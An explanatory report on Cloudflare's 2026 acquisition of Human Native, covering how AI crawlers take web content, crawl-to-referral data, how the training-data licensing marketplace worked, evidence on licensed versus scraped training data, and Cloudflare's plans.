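# Cloudflare's acquisition of Human Native, a marketplace for AI training data

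## How AI companies take content from websites, and why Cloudflare stands in between

Cloudflare, an American company whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the world's websites, announced on 15 January 2026 that it had acquired Human Native, a London start-up that ran a marketplace for AI training data. In its press release, Cloudflare (2026) presented the purchase as a step towards a web where AI companies find content, see a price and pay it.

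Until now, AI companies have mostly taken content from the web without paying for it, using the same kind of program that search engines have run since the 1990s.

### What crawlers fetch, and what for

A crawler is a program that automatically downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. AI developers, meaning companies that train AI models or build products on them, use the downloaded pages in three ways.

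One use is training, in which a developer builds a model from content before anyone asks it a question. Training takes text in bulk, and the finished model need not cite any of it. According to Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), a study of publishers' dealings with technology companies, the New York Times found that its articles made up 1.2% of a reconstruction of the training data for an early OpenAI model. Another use is search indexing, in which a crawler records what a page contains so that a search engine can list it with a link. A third is retrieval, in which a program fetches content when someone asks a question so that a model can answer from it. For example, when somebody asks a chatbot about flights, a program reads an airline's page. Agents, AI systems that visit sites and act on a user's behalf, fetch pages similarly.

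OpenAI runs a separate program for each purpose (GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, ChatGPT-User for fetching pages at a user's request), so a content owner can allow one and refuse another. Google mostly doesn't separate them. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a July 2026 Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, criticizes Google for using its main crawler to gather pages for both search and AI products. Google does let sites opt out of AI training through Google-Extended, but this is only a label in a site's instructions, so a network has no separate crawler to block.

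Training is the largest declared purpose of AI bots' requests on Cloudflare's network, accounting for 43.8% of them in October 2026, according to SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public statistics. Mixed-purpose crawlers made 39.2% of the requests, search crawlers 11.6% (up from 2.6% in January) and user-triggered fetches 3.9%. These shares are less certain than they look, because Cloudflare has reclassified requests after publishing the data. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) compared successive downloads of the same data and found that Cloudflare had moved about eight percentage points of August's requests from search to training.

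### The path of a request

Websites have traditionally refused crawlers with a text file called robots.txt, which Martijn Koster devised in 1994. To opt out of OpenAI's training, a site names GPTBot in the file and, on the next line, disallows the whole site. The crawler should read the file and obey the rules listed under its name, but its operator chooses that name, and the crawler can fetch the pages whether or not it has read the rules. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the formal standard, states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

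Cloudflare can do more than ask, because of where it sits. Its Cloudflare documentation describes the route that a request takes:

1. The content owner hands Cloudflare the job of answering for the site's domain name. When any computer asks the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, which numerical address belongs to that name, Cloudflare now gives the answer.
2. A crawler that wants a page makes this enquiry. Cloudflare replies with an address on its own network and keeps the address of the site's server to itself.
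3. The crawler sends its request for the page to the address it received, so the request reaches Cloudflare first.
4. Cloudflare either forwards the request to the site's server or deals with it on the server's behalf. Engineers call a go-between of this kind a reverse proxy.

Site owners usually sign up for this because it makes pages load faster and absorbs attacks. But a company that handles every request before the site does can also decide what happens to each one. It can let a crawler through, refuse it, or send a price with HTTP 402, the web's long-reserved and little-used "Payment Required" response code. A crawler can't get the page by ignoring a 402, as it can by ignoring a robots.txt file.

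To charge a crawler, Cloudflare also has to know who runs it. Any program can call itself "GPTBot" in its request, so Cloudflare requires one of three kinds of proof from the bots it lists as verified: a cryptographic signature on the request, a published list of the operator's network addresses together with a stable name, or a reverse lookup that traces the address back to the operator's domain. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) criticized Anthropic for lagging in verification that summer, which made it easier for others to pose as its crawler.

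The arrangement works best on crawlers that identify themselves. Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, that detection systems catch traffic that declares itself or matches a known pattern, but AI-driven browsers that imitate a person's behaviour often get past them. Cloudflare can also control only new requests to sites on its network, so it can't do anything about other sites or about copies that AI developers took years ago.

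### Visitors in exchange for pages

Content owners put up with crawlers for decades because they got visitors in return. Allen and Smith's blog post announcing the acquisition, *Human Native is joining Cloudflare*, describes a thirty-year bargain in which search engines and social networks send visitors to publishers, who make money from them through advertising, subscriptions or direct support. A search listing showed only a title and a line or two, so anyone who wanted the rest had to click.

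An answer engine is a search service that replies with a written answer as well as links, so its users have much less reason to click a link. A website still pays to serve the engine's crawler. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, summarised research by Cloudflare and ETH Zurich which found that this cost can be higher than the number of requests would suggest. Websites rely on caches, which store ready-made copies of popular pages and drop pages nobody asks for. AI crawlers request long sequences of rarely visited pages, which pushes the popular pages out of the cache, and the site's own server then has to produce them again.

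Cloudflare measures the bargain by the crawl-to-referral ratio, which is the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch from sites for each visitor the company sends back. Belson and Rhea explain the calculation in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*. The numerator is every request for an HTML page (the document that holds a page's text) from any of the company's crawlers, whatever the purpose. The denominator is every HTML request with a "Referer" header naming one of the company's sites. Browsers often send this header when someone follows a link, to tell the new site where the visitor came from. Belson and Rhea write that older kinds of search crawlers scanned a site's content a couple of times or less for each visitor they sent.

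In July 2025, the ratio was about 38,000 to 1 for Anthropic and 1,091 to 1 for OpenAI. Both figures are still quoted, but they are badly out of date.

| Pages crawled per visitor sent | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 38,066 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

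The 2025 column comes from Cloudflare and the rest from SEOmator, a seller of search-optimisation tools that downloaded the figures from Cloudflare's statistics site, Radar. When the early numbers came out, Anthropic told Dataconomy (2025) that it could not confirm them, and that its new web search feature was sending sites a rapidly growing number of visitors. The later figures are consistent with the claim about visitors. SEOmator attributes the fall to products that link to their sources. That probably explains most of it, but SEOmator's data also show that Anthropic's main crawler fell from 19.5% of all crawler traffic in July to 11.8% in October. Perplexity's figure rose, even though its answer engine links to sources, because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals. Cloudflare has counted no referrals from Mistral, a French AI developer, since August.

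OpenAI's October figure is mostly an artefact, because that month links in ChatGPT stopped passing the header that Cloudflare counts. ChatGPT also tags its links in a second way, and SEOmator found that tagged visits to its own site rose 48% from September to October, while the share carrying the header fell from about half to almost none. OpenAI's weekly ratio rose from 361 to 1,995 over the same weeks. Missing headers were already a problem before then. Belson and Rhea warned in 2025 that visitors from Claude's app, and probably from other companies' apps, arrive without the header, so the ratios may be too high by an unknown amount.

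All of this fits poorly with Cloudflare's case for the acquisition. Allen and Smith wrote in January 2026 that the ratios were "skyrocketing", with tens of thousands of crawls per human visitor. Among the companies in the table, only Anthropic had a ratio that high. Its ratio had risen since July but was far below the January 2025 figure of 286,930, and it then fell by about 99% over the next nine months.

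A better ratio doesn't really mean the bargain is improving, because it leaves out how many visitors there are. In October 2026 Google still sent 91.2% of all referrals in Cloudflare's data, while Claude's website sent 0.4% and ChatGPT's sent 0.17%. The ChatGPT figure is an undercount for the reason just given. AI products could send far more visitors per page crawled and still not replace a modest loss of readers from Google. Changes in clicks on Google's results matter much more to a content owner than anything Anthropic does.

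The best-known evidence on those clicks is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew collected 68,879 different Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. It ran the searches again between 7 and 17 April through an outside service and found that 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

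Google called the method "flawed" and the set of queries "skewed", PPC Land reported. The criticism has some merit, because Pew observed people rather than running an experiment, and the searches that bring up a summary differ from those that do not. A summary appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and for 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a shop's name is looking for its site, while someone who types a full question may want only a fact and might have read it off the results page even without a summary. So we cannot attribute the whole halving to the summaries. Pew's delay in repeating the searches must also have put some of them in the wrong group, but random errors of that sort would, if anything, make the difference look smaller.

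Later studies also have limits, but they point the same way. Ahrefs, a search-software company, looked at 300,000 search terms and found that Google's AI summaries were associated with 34.5% fewer clicks on the top result in April 2025, and with 58% fewer in a follow-up published in February 2026. Cloudflare saw referrals from Google fall 15% between January and April 2025 at a group of news sites that use its network. PPC Land cites data from Chartbeat, an audience-measurement firm, showing that Google Search's share of page views roughly halved between the start of 2024 and February 2026, to 5.8%. None of this isolates the effect of AI summaries from other changes by Google and its users in those two years, but it is hard to dispute that search sends publishers fewer readers than it did.

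### How much of the traffic is automated

Cloudflare's other much-quoted figure is the share of web traffic that comes from bots, which made 57.4% of the requests for HTML pages on its network in the seven days to 5 June 2026. People made the other 42.6%. PPC Land's figures for 2025 already put the human share on the same network at 43.5%, so the change was less sudden than news reports suggested. Those reports treated the June figure as the moment when machines overtook humans, more than a year earlier than Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had predicted.

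By October 2026 the human share had fallen to 35.0%, and bots made up the other 65%. Part of that last drop may come from a change in what Cloudflare classifies as automated. TechnologyChecker suspects such a change because Cloudflare's bot count jumped on the same day, 24 September, in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

Bots' share of traffic depends on which requests are counted. TechnologyChecker puts it at 35.5% for the third quarter of 2026 when all requests are included, not just those for HTML pages. A person's browser also makes separate requests for a page's pictures, scripts and fonts, whereas a crawler mostly requests the text. Counting only HTML pages is a reasonable way to measure who reads publishers' writing, but it does not support the claim that most internet traffic is now non-human. Other firms measure traffic differently. Thales, a French security company, puts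 bots at 53% and says they overtook humans in 2023. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that no standard method exists because no single provider sees the whole web.

Most of these bots have nothing to do with AI, either. AI bots made 6.3% of the HTML requests in October, mixed-purpose crawlers such as Googlebot made 4.0%, and other automated programs made 54.6%. This last category includes services that check whether a site is still up. Cloudflare's own breakdown therefore does not support Weiss and colleagues when they call bot traffic "agent traffic" and announce, under the heading "The agentic Internet is here", that it has passed 50%.

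Cloudflare has a commercial interest in how this story is told. It published the first crawl-to-referral ratios on 1 July 2025, the day it launched its system for charging crawlers, and a year later Weiss and colleagues credited its tools with creating the "scarcity" that gives publishers leverage over AI companies. Cloudflare also sells to AI companies, and Weiss and colleagues count nearly 80% of the leading ones as customers. The data cover only sites that use Cloudflare, a very large but non-random sample of the web. To its credit, Cloudflare lets anyone download the monthly series, which is how outsiders noticed the relabelled crawlers and the missing ChatGPT referrals, but it keeps the underlying request logs to itself.

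## How Human Native sold licensed data to AI developers

Cloudflare can charge only for requests that pass through its network, whereas Human Native, the start-up it bought, mostly sought to license content that crawlers couldn't reach. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Licensing Startups Bloom in Wake of Copyright Legal Battles* (2025), Matt Hervey, Human Native's head of legal and policy, said AI developers wanted the archives of scientific publishers, music and video in specialist formats, and "just weird content they haven't trained on before". Developers that refused to pay for such material didn't get the files, but Human Native had no more power than publishers did to make them pay for content already on the open web.

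### The founders and their money

James Smith and Jack Galilee started Human Native in London in April 2024. Smith had been an engineer and product manager at Google and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Galilee had worked on machine-learning systems at Grail, a medical technology company.

Smith came to the idea from the developers' side, having helped to put the first DeepMind model on Android phones. Android had three billion users, but Smith told Maddyness, a start-up news site, that a shortage of safe, reliable data held the team back and made it hard to measure what the model achieved. When generative AI took off, Smith wondered why developers had no easy way to buy good data. Galilee came to the idea from the side of publishers and record labels, which were angry that developers trained models on their work without paying. Each of them could in principle strike its own deal with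 each developer, but Galilee thought this almost impossible at the volumes of data that generative AI needs.

Human Native quickly raised a seed round of £2.8 million (about $3.6 million), led by two London venture capital firms, LocalGlobe and Mercuri. The round closed in May 2024, according to Harbottle & Lewis, the law firm that advised Mercuri. In UKTN's *Licensed AI data marketplace startup raises £2.8m*, LocalGlobe's Ziv Reichert said the investors saw case-by-case licensing as impractical, and scraping data and then cleaning it as unsustainable. The round was small by AI standards. Smith told a House of Lords inquiry that November that £100,000 pays for about one engineer for one year (Communications and Digital Committee, *Scaling up*, 2024), so the whole round would have paid for about 28 engineers for a year. The company was not yet profitable.

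Human Native spent some of the money on people who already knew how to license content. The Fortune article *Startup that wants to be the eBay for AI data* (Kahn, 2024) described the main hires. Madhav Chinnappa, who worked on rights at the BBC for a decade and then ran Google's partnerships with news organisations, became vice-president of partnerships. Tim Palmer, another Google veteran, advised on business development. Google had laid both of them off that summer. Hervey had been a partner at an international law firm and had edited a book on the law of AI. The company's advisers included Ed Newton-Rex, a musician who once led the audio team at Stability AI and later became a prominent critic of how AI companies treat copyright.

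Smith liked to say that generative AI was in its "Napster era", and repeated the phrase in Cloudflare's press release about the acquisition. Napster let people swap music files without paying, until American courts stopped it in 2001. Paid downloads and streaming came afterwards. The comparison is a good one, but it also points to a difficulty for Human Native, which was trying to sell licensed data while AI developers could still take data without paying.

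### What happened in a sale

Smith told Kahn that developers who wanted to buy data often could not find out who held it or, if they did, whom to speak to. Negotiations then took so long that some feared falling behind rivals who scraped data instead. To address this, Human Native offered a catalogue of text, video, audio, music and computer code in many languages. Rights holders could add their material for free, according to the product description in SourceForge's software directory entry, *Human Native AI*.

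Someone who holds a copy of a work may not have the right to license it. Smith gave MPs the example of television in the House of Commons' *AI and Copyright* (2025). A producer may need permission from the writers, the other producers, the people on screen, whoever owns the background music, and perhaps the maker of a drink on a table in the shot. Older contracts don't help, because nobody wrote "AI training rights" into them until about the middle of 2023. These problems made some of the richest archives the hardest to sell. Smith wanted the government to let rights holders go ahead after making their best effort to contact everyone, much as existing schemes allow when a copyright owner has died or cannot be found.

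Human Native then cleaned and indexed each archive so that developers could use it. An archive may contain duplicate articles or unlabelled video files, which a developer would otherwise have to sort out before training. The company also hoped to sell its cleaning tools separately, along with tools for controlling who in an organisation may use which data.

Human Native then tested, or benchmarked, each dataset to demonstrate its quality and value, according to FinSMEs' *Human Native AI Raises £2.8M in Seed Funding* (2024). Its short product descriptions don't specify a method, but one natural test is to train one small model with the dataset and another without it, then compare their scores. Whatever the method, the result would depend heavily on the buyer. A collection of commercial contracts could be worth a lot to a company building a tool for lawyers, much less if that company already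 owns a similar collection, and nothing to a company that generates music. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists measuring this "context-dependent value" among the field's open research problems.

The price Human Native recommended was an informed guess based on its analysis, and the rights holder decided what to charge. The developer could pay a subscription, a fee for each use or a share of its revenue.

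The rights holder also chose which uses to allow, and could opt out of generative AI altogether. How long a licence lasted mattered as much as what it covered. Smith described three kinds to the Lords:

| Licence | What the developer may do | When the seller can charge again |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual | Use the content for ever | Never |
| Time-limited | Train any number of models during the term | When the term ends |
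| Lifetime of a model | Train and keep one model | When the developer builds the next model |

Smith said that perpetual licences were relatively rare and probably ill-advised. A time-limited licence offers only limited protection, because its expiry does not remove what a model has already learned from the content. Unless the contract forbids it, a developer could train a model in the last month of the term and go on selling it for years. Researchers are trying to make models "unlearn" particular data, but Smith did not find the work promising and thought it better to reconsider the data whenever a developer builds a new model from scratch.

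Human Native wanted the contract to use mostly standard terms. Hervey told Kahn that some commercial terms would always be bespoke and that the company would support those too. But he saw a chance to shape norms for the whole market, which a start-up can do only before common practices are established.

A marketplace could also reduce the work of delivering data. Smith told MPs that a developer wanting a package of British news might license from three or four publishers, and each licence would require a new negotiation, a new legal document and a new technical connection for extracting the articles. He then gave the example of a developer wanting 40 newspapers from around the world. As an illustration, if five developers wanted the same 40 newspapers, they would need 200 separate connections to the publishers. With a marketplace in the middle, each of the 45 companies would need only one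 connection. A marketplace reduces the work of negotiation less, because each publisher can still want a different price.

Finally, Human Native had to collect the money and distribute it, keeping a commission. Kahn did not report the commission rate, and the company had not disclosed whether it had any revenue. Smith thought collecting societies, which already gather royalties for musicians and authors, might handle much of the distribution.

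A buyer could also get a compliance report listing what it had licensed, to show to any regulator that asked. Martin Wrigley, one of the MPs at the hearing, pointed out that such reports depend on developers acknowledging everything else that went into their models. He was right, because a marketplace has records of what it delivered but not of what a customer scraped elsewhere. Human Native had earlier promised to help with this, and FinSMEs reported in June 2024 that the company was developing tools to protect rights holders against infringement by AI systems. But in February 2025 Smith told MPs that the company concentrated on what goes into models and was not working on detecting copied material in their output.

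### Buyers, sellers and small publishers

Human Native had to attract AI developers and rights holders at the same time. Developers won't spend time on a catalogue with few datasets, and rights holders won't clear rights and prepare archives for one with few buyers. Smith told Maddyness this was the company's biggest challenge, because each side moved at its own pace. He told the Lords there was demand from both sides, and told MPs that Human Native was working with some of the world's best AI laboratories, though he didn't name them.

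Small publishers had the most to gain. Chinnappa told Kahn that he had helped write Google's playbook for these situations, and that a big technology company makes as few deals as it can and makes them with big media companies. One example is the Financial Times, whose policy director, Matt Rogerson, told MPs that it was the first British publisher to sign contracts with OpenAI. Sajeeda Merali, whose trade body represents more than 200 magazine publishers, some of them tiny, told the same hearing that she agreed with Human Native on the need for a licensing economy.

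Human Native planned to pool material from several small publishers into a package large enough, or specialised enough, to interest a developer. Pooling helps mainly because each deal has a fixed cost. Suppose a deal costs a developer £20,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time, and one trade magazine's archive is worth £5,000 to the developer (both figures are invented). The developer would not buy that archive alone. Fifty such archives under one contract are worth £250,000, which makes the same £20,000 a minor expense.

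Michael Carroll, a law professor at Washington College of Law, gave reason to doubt the £5,000 figure. He told Bloomberg Law that small, "artisanal" collections would not be worth much to AI companies, which care about scale, unless a developer wanted a model to imitate a particular artist. If he is right, pooling small collections would still earn each owner very little. Hervey's remark about weird content suggests that developers who have already trained their models on the whole public web will pay for what it lacks. The two views are compatible, because fifty magazines about different hobbies add little to a large model's training data, but fifty archives of engineering manuals that never went online might add a good deal. Pooling therefore offered least to the general-interest websites that were losing the most visitors.

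News publishers were also cautious because a licence to train on an archive did not address their main worry. Rogerson told MPs that this worry had shifted from training to products that use current journalism to answer readers' questions. Smith agreed that continuing access to fresh information was a separate opportunity and said developers were already signing licences for it, but Human Native had built its business around training.

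Much of this was still manual in late 2024. Only selected customers could use the platform. Human Native's staff searched for datasets, introduced buyers to sellers and worked with both to get a contract signed. "It is not eBay yet," Palmer told Kahn. "It's not a zero human touch proposition." This was a reasonable way to start, since the company needed to negotiate some individual contracts before it could write a standard one. But it was still paying for much of the custom work that its platform was supposed to remove, and a commission on a small sale might not have covered the cost.

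Kahn's article also named Cloudflare, whose chief executive, Matthew Prince, had been talking about a similar marketplace for AI data, as a possible competitor. Cloudflare bought Human Native fifteen months later.

### The video licence

After the acquisition, Smith described one deal, without naming either party, in Digiday's *Cloudflare’s Human Native acquisition signals a new content economy for publishers*. The buyer was a British AI start-up that, according to Smith, had already taken all the video it could find on the internet. Human Native began to supply it with data from British video production companies that had worked on Hollywood films.

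One of these companies depended on one project at a time and had tight budgets. Such a company hires a large crew for a major film, and the crew leaves for other short jobs when it is finished. Working for the AI developer kept the company's studio busy between films and gave its staff steadier employment. This suggests that the company was making new footage to order as well as, or instead of, licensing old films, although Smith did not say so. New footage would also have avoided the hardest part of the rights problem, because everyone involved could agree to AI training before filming.

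The production company received one payment upfront and was due a bonus if the developer's revenue reached agreed targets. The artists' contracts worked like film royalties, so everyone involved earned a further payment whenever the developer used the resulting datasets for training. Smith gave no figures, but said that in the earliest deals the AI companies reached their revenue targets in under 12 months, which triggered the second round of payments. He said he would now set a "more aggressive" structure of targets and bonuses.

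It isn't obvious what that should mean, since a higher target alone is worse for the seller. The invented figures below show the total paid under three contracts, each with £100,000 upfront.

| Developer's highest yearly revenue | Contract A: £50,000 bonus at £2 million | Contract B: £200,000 bonus at £10 million | Contract C: both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
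| £3 million | £150,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| £12 million | £150,000 | £300,000 | £350,000 |

Contract A resembles Smith's early deals. The developer passes £2 million in revenue within the year and pays the bonus, and the seller gets nothing from later growth. Contract B rewards the seller for that growth but pays no bonus if the developer's revenue stalls at £3 million. Contract C always pays the seller at least as much as either of the others, and more once revenue reaches £10 million, so a developer would presumably want something in return, such as a smaller upfront payment. A start-up short of cash might gladly agree to that, but the production company might not, because it has a crew to pay between films.

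Whatever the targets, a bonus tied to the developer's revenue depends on its engineers, its marketing and everyone else's data as well as on the licensed footage, so the seller is in effect taking a small stake in the whole business without owning shares. The seller also relies on the developer's accounts to know when a target has been met, just as the artists rely on the developer's records of what it trained and when. Human Native could count the files it delivered, but it depended on the buyer for any figures after that.

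### Whether licensed data makes better models

In their post announcing the acquisition, Allen and Smith made the stronger claim that one customer, "a prominent UK video AI company", had thrown away its existing training data after achieving superior results with data from Human Native. They wrote that it would train only on licensed content from then on. The customer is probably the start-up in Digiday's story, though neither account names it. The claim is anecdotal, with no measure of "superior" and no details of the comparison, and Smith had co-founded the company that sold the data.

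Something like it may well have happened, but a developer can have legal as well as performance reasons to delete data. Smith told the Lords about a dinner with an engineer from a leading AI company, who said that having to scrap a model because of data it had no permission to use could be a billion-dollar mistake. Kahn reported that start-ups with legally risky data might also struggle to get business insurance. A small developer that had found a lawful supply could sensibly delete its scraped videos even if they were just as good. Better new data does not by itself explain the deletion, because a developer can usually train on old and new data together. Dropping the old data would improve performance only if that data was making the model worse or using computing time that could go to better data.

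Settling the matter would require training the same model once on scraped video, once on an equal amount of licensed video, and once on scraped video cleaned and labelled as carefully as the licensed video, which is expensive. Moonvalley, an AI company that trains video models on licensed footage, explains in *BEYOND THE FRAME* that it could not train a "clean" and a "non-clean" model to compare them, because a big model is trained only once. VentureBeat reported that Moonvalley spent several months arranging to license footage directly from its creators, at a time when many in the industry thought a fully licensed model could not be built. Moonvalley's model shows that one can be built, but it has not been compared with the same model trained on scraped footage.

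Researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of permission with text, where small models need little enough computing power to be trained several times. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec, Ansaripour and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on web text with and without the sites that had opted out of AI crawling. As of January 2025, leaving those sites out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge. In specialised fields such as biomedical research, however, the models did worse without the major publishers. The effect depended on whether the excluded pages held knowledge that was scarce elsewhere, not on permission itself, which a model cannot detect.

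*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when different kinds of publishers' material were added to the training data of Norwegian models. Books and newspapers together tended to improve performance, but fiction seemed to harm it. Novels and newspapers have the same legal status, so that status doesn't explain the difference. A developer that paid to license both, assuming that licensed text is better, would have wasted part of its budget.

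The best-known attempt to do without unlicensed text is the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse. Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, used it to train two models of seven billion parameters. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained with similar amounts of computing on text that included unlicensed material. They also trained identical smaller models on the Common Pile and on earlier openly licensed collections, and the Common Pile produced the better ones. All of those collections were openly licensed, so the improvement must have come from the choice and filtering of the text. The results are encouraging for developers who want to stay within the law, but they show only parity with models from 2023. The team also didn't buy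 anything from a marketplace, since openly licensed text is free.

The nearest equivalent for pictures is an older study, *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper, Collins and colleagues, 2023). It trained image generators on photographs under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. Human judges rated the largest of these generators about level with Stable Diffusion 2, a leading model trained on a far bigger scraped collection. Most of the photographs had no usable captions, so the researchers had another AI model write them. Careful captioning seems to make up for much of the disadvantage of a smaller collection, and developers can caption scraped pictures just as easily.

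None of these experiments used professionally made video, so we can't tell from them whether Human Native's customer got better results. If it did, they make the explanation Smith gave Digiday much more likely than the alternative. He said the production companies supplied video with more detailed, organised descriptions than the developer's model had ever had. A crew can record what is in a shot, and how it was lit and filmed, while filming it. A developer with a clip from the internet has to work all that out afterwards, and will sometimes get it wrong. If that was the advantage, the developer was paying for the crew's work and got the licence along with it.

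## What Cloudflare bought in January 2026 and what it said it would do

Cloudflare announced the purchase on 15 January 2026 in a press release and in the blog post that Smith wrote with Will Allen, Cloudflare's vice-president of publisher products. Both use the words "has acquired". But the legal notice at the foot of the release treats "the potential timing of the closing" as uncertain, which may be why some accounts described the purchase as pending. The deal may have been signed but not yet closed, since the two can be weeks apart, or Cloudflare may have reused old wording, as companies often do in these notices. By 10 February Matthew Prince was telling investors that the team "fit right in at Cloudflare", so the deal had almost certainly closed by then.

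### The price

Cloudflare gave no price in either announcement, but its accounts suggest a small one. Cloudflare (2026) reported spending $9.1 million in cash on all its acquisitions in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting any cash the acquired companies held. That total probably also covers Astro, which makes a tool for building websites and whose purchase Cloudflare (2026) announced one day after Human Native's.

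Cloudflare could have paid partly in shares, which the cash figure leaves out. Its balance sheet records what it acquired with shares as well as with cash. Goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for companies beyond the value of their identifiable assets, rose by $6.9 million during the quarter. The value of acquired software and similar assets fell by $3.5 million, but Cloudflare wrote off $7.2 million of it in the same period, so it must have added about $3.7 million. The two additions total a little under $11 million for everything it bought that quarter. This estimate is rough because exchange rates can change these values, and it excludes any shares that the founders receive only if they stay, because accountants treat those as pay.

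Human Native probably sold for less than $10 million. Less than two years earlier, it had raised about $3.6 million from seed investors. If they took a minority stake, as seed investors usually do, they valued the whole company at more than $7.2 million and may have made little or no profit on the sale.

These sums were tiny for Cloudflare. Its 2025 revenue was $2,167.9 million, so it took in as much as Human Native's seed round about every 15 hours.

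### Blocking, optimising and selling

In the press release, Cloudflare said content owners could block AI companies, optimise their content for AI, or offer it for sale at a fair price. It promised tools for all three.

Whether a site should let AI crawlers in depends on how its owner makes money. In Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Prince gave the example of Cloudflare's developer documentation, which the company wants in every large language model. A developer who asks a chatbot how to build something may end up using Cloudflare. But a site that relies on advertising may lose readers if a crawler takes its articles.

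An owner who wants to charge AI developers for content usually has to be able to block their crawlers first, because developers have little reason to pay for pages they can crawl for free. Cloudflare could already block crawlers, and it was testing Pay Per Crawl, its system for charging them by the page. It wanted Human Native's help with preparing content so that AI developers could find it, see a price and buy it, as Human Native had done for its own customers.

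Cloudflare probably needed the most help with pricing. It can see how often crawlers request a page, but not how much the page improves a model or an answer. At its *Investor Day* (2026) in June, Cloudflare showed crawling figures for two unnamed sites and claimed in the heading that such data lets it "price niche content programmatically".

| Crawl attempts | Sample publisher | Sample health site |
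|---|---|---|
| AI content scrapers | 23 million | 112,000 |
| Requests for users of AI chatbots | 120 million | 787 million |

These figures can help a site decide what to sell. The health site should consider charging for retrieval before training, while the publisher may have something to sell for both. But neither site can use the figures to set a price, because a crawler that fetches pages for free will fetch some that its owner would never buy. Human Native tested datasets to try to measure the value that traffic figures miss.

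It is less clear how well Human Native's methods would transfer to websites. Its staff could clean a video archive once and deliver it as a package, but a news site changes all day and much of its value comes from being up to date. Allen and Smith linked the team's work to the AI Index, Cloudflare's planned service for sending developers structured updates when a site changes. They argued that a crawled collection can be full of duplicates, spam and illegal material, and that developers spend a lot on engineering and computing to process it. They also linked the acquisition to x402, an open protocol for payments between machines. Cloudflare had announced its work on both before it bought Human Native, and Allen and Smith wrote only that the team would help speed up that work.

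### Act 4

On 10 February, during Cloudflare's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), a Morgan Stanley analyst asked how Human Native and Astro fitted into the company's plans. Prince replied that Cloudflare was always looking for "really smart teams" and that both were good examples. He said Human Native's people were helping Cloudflare think through the internet's next business model. He expected the internet to move away from advertising and subscriptions and towards "something else".

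Prince did not mention the marketplace, its customers or its revenue in his answer. This omission and the low price suggest that Cloudflare mainly wanted Human Native's team.

Cloudflare calls this line of business Act 4, or Act IV. It numbers its businesses like the acts of a play:

- Act 1 protects websites and makes them faster.
- Act 2 controls who can reach a company's internal systems and data.
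- Act 3 is a platform on which developers build and run software.
- Act 4, in Prince's words, is "helping invent the future business model of the internet".

Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, presented Act 4 at the Investor Day in June, describing it in her slides as Act 1 plus Act 3. The websites that Cloudflare protects supply the content, and the AI companies and developers that use its network and platform provide the demand. She listed six things a working market needs: reliable scarcity, analytics, a way to discover value, streamlined workflows, neutrality and a payment system. Human Native's experience was most relevant to discovering value and streamlining workflows, but the company's name does not appear in the text of the slides.

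Prince has emphasized Cloudflare's neutrality. The company does not publish news or build a leading AI model, and he told investors in February that both publishers and AI companies would rather deal with it than with Microsoft or Amazon, which had announced their own content marketplaces. This is a reasonable selling point, but Cloudflare has money at stake on both sides. On the same call, Prince announced a two-year, $85 million contract with an AI company and a three-year, $3.1 million contract with an American media company. Cloudflare would have a lot to lose if it pushed its biggest AI customers too hard, but it would have little to offer them as a broker if publishers stopped trusting it.

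In May, Prince still called the future business model an open question and thought there might be several answers. One possibility was a payment of far less than a cent for each request an agent makes to a website, though he said no payment system could yet handle that many transactions. Another was to extend licensing to small sites, since large media groups such as Condé Nast can negotiate for themselves.

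Prince said one of Cloudflare's six main priorities for 2026 was to bring in the first revenue it could pass back to these smaller sites, and he was "pretty confident" it would. Human Native had planned to pool material from small publishers to address much the same problem.

### A licensing system or a better product

Digiday described Cloudflare as building a licensing system for publishers, and Allen and Smith described the deal the same way. Publishers already had tools for keeping crawlers out, but these gave AI developers little reason to come back and pay. Smith again cited the quality of licensed data as a reason to do so, and said it would also save developers time. Allen told Digiday that the AI Index, then in a private test, had shown promise, but he would not give details.

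David Buttle, a media consultant who used to run platform strategy at the Financial Times, was less impressed and saw the acquisition as a tactical move to improve Cloudflare's service for delivering web pages and win more customers for it. He also called the product "vendor locked", because publishers had to use Cloudflare to sell through its marketplace. The legal notice in the press release gives him some support, as it mentions plans to integrate Human Native's technology into Pay Per Crawl and make the result available to "all current and potential Cloudflare customers".

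The restriction affects some sellers more than others. Cloudflare has a free plan, so a small site can become a customer at little cost. A large publisher with a contract elsewhere might have to move its whole site. A film company with footage on its own drives, the kind of seller Human Native used to serve, may not need a web network. Having to join Cloudflare would make the marketplace worse for that company than it was before the acquisition.

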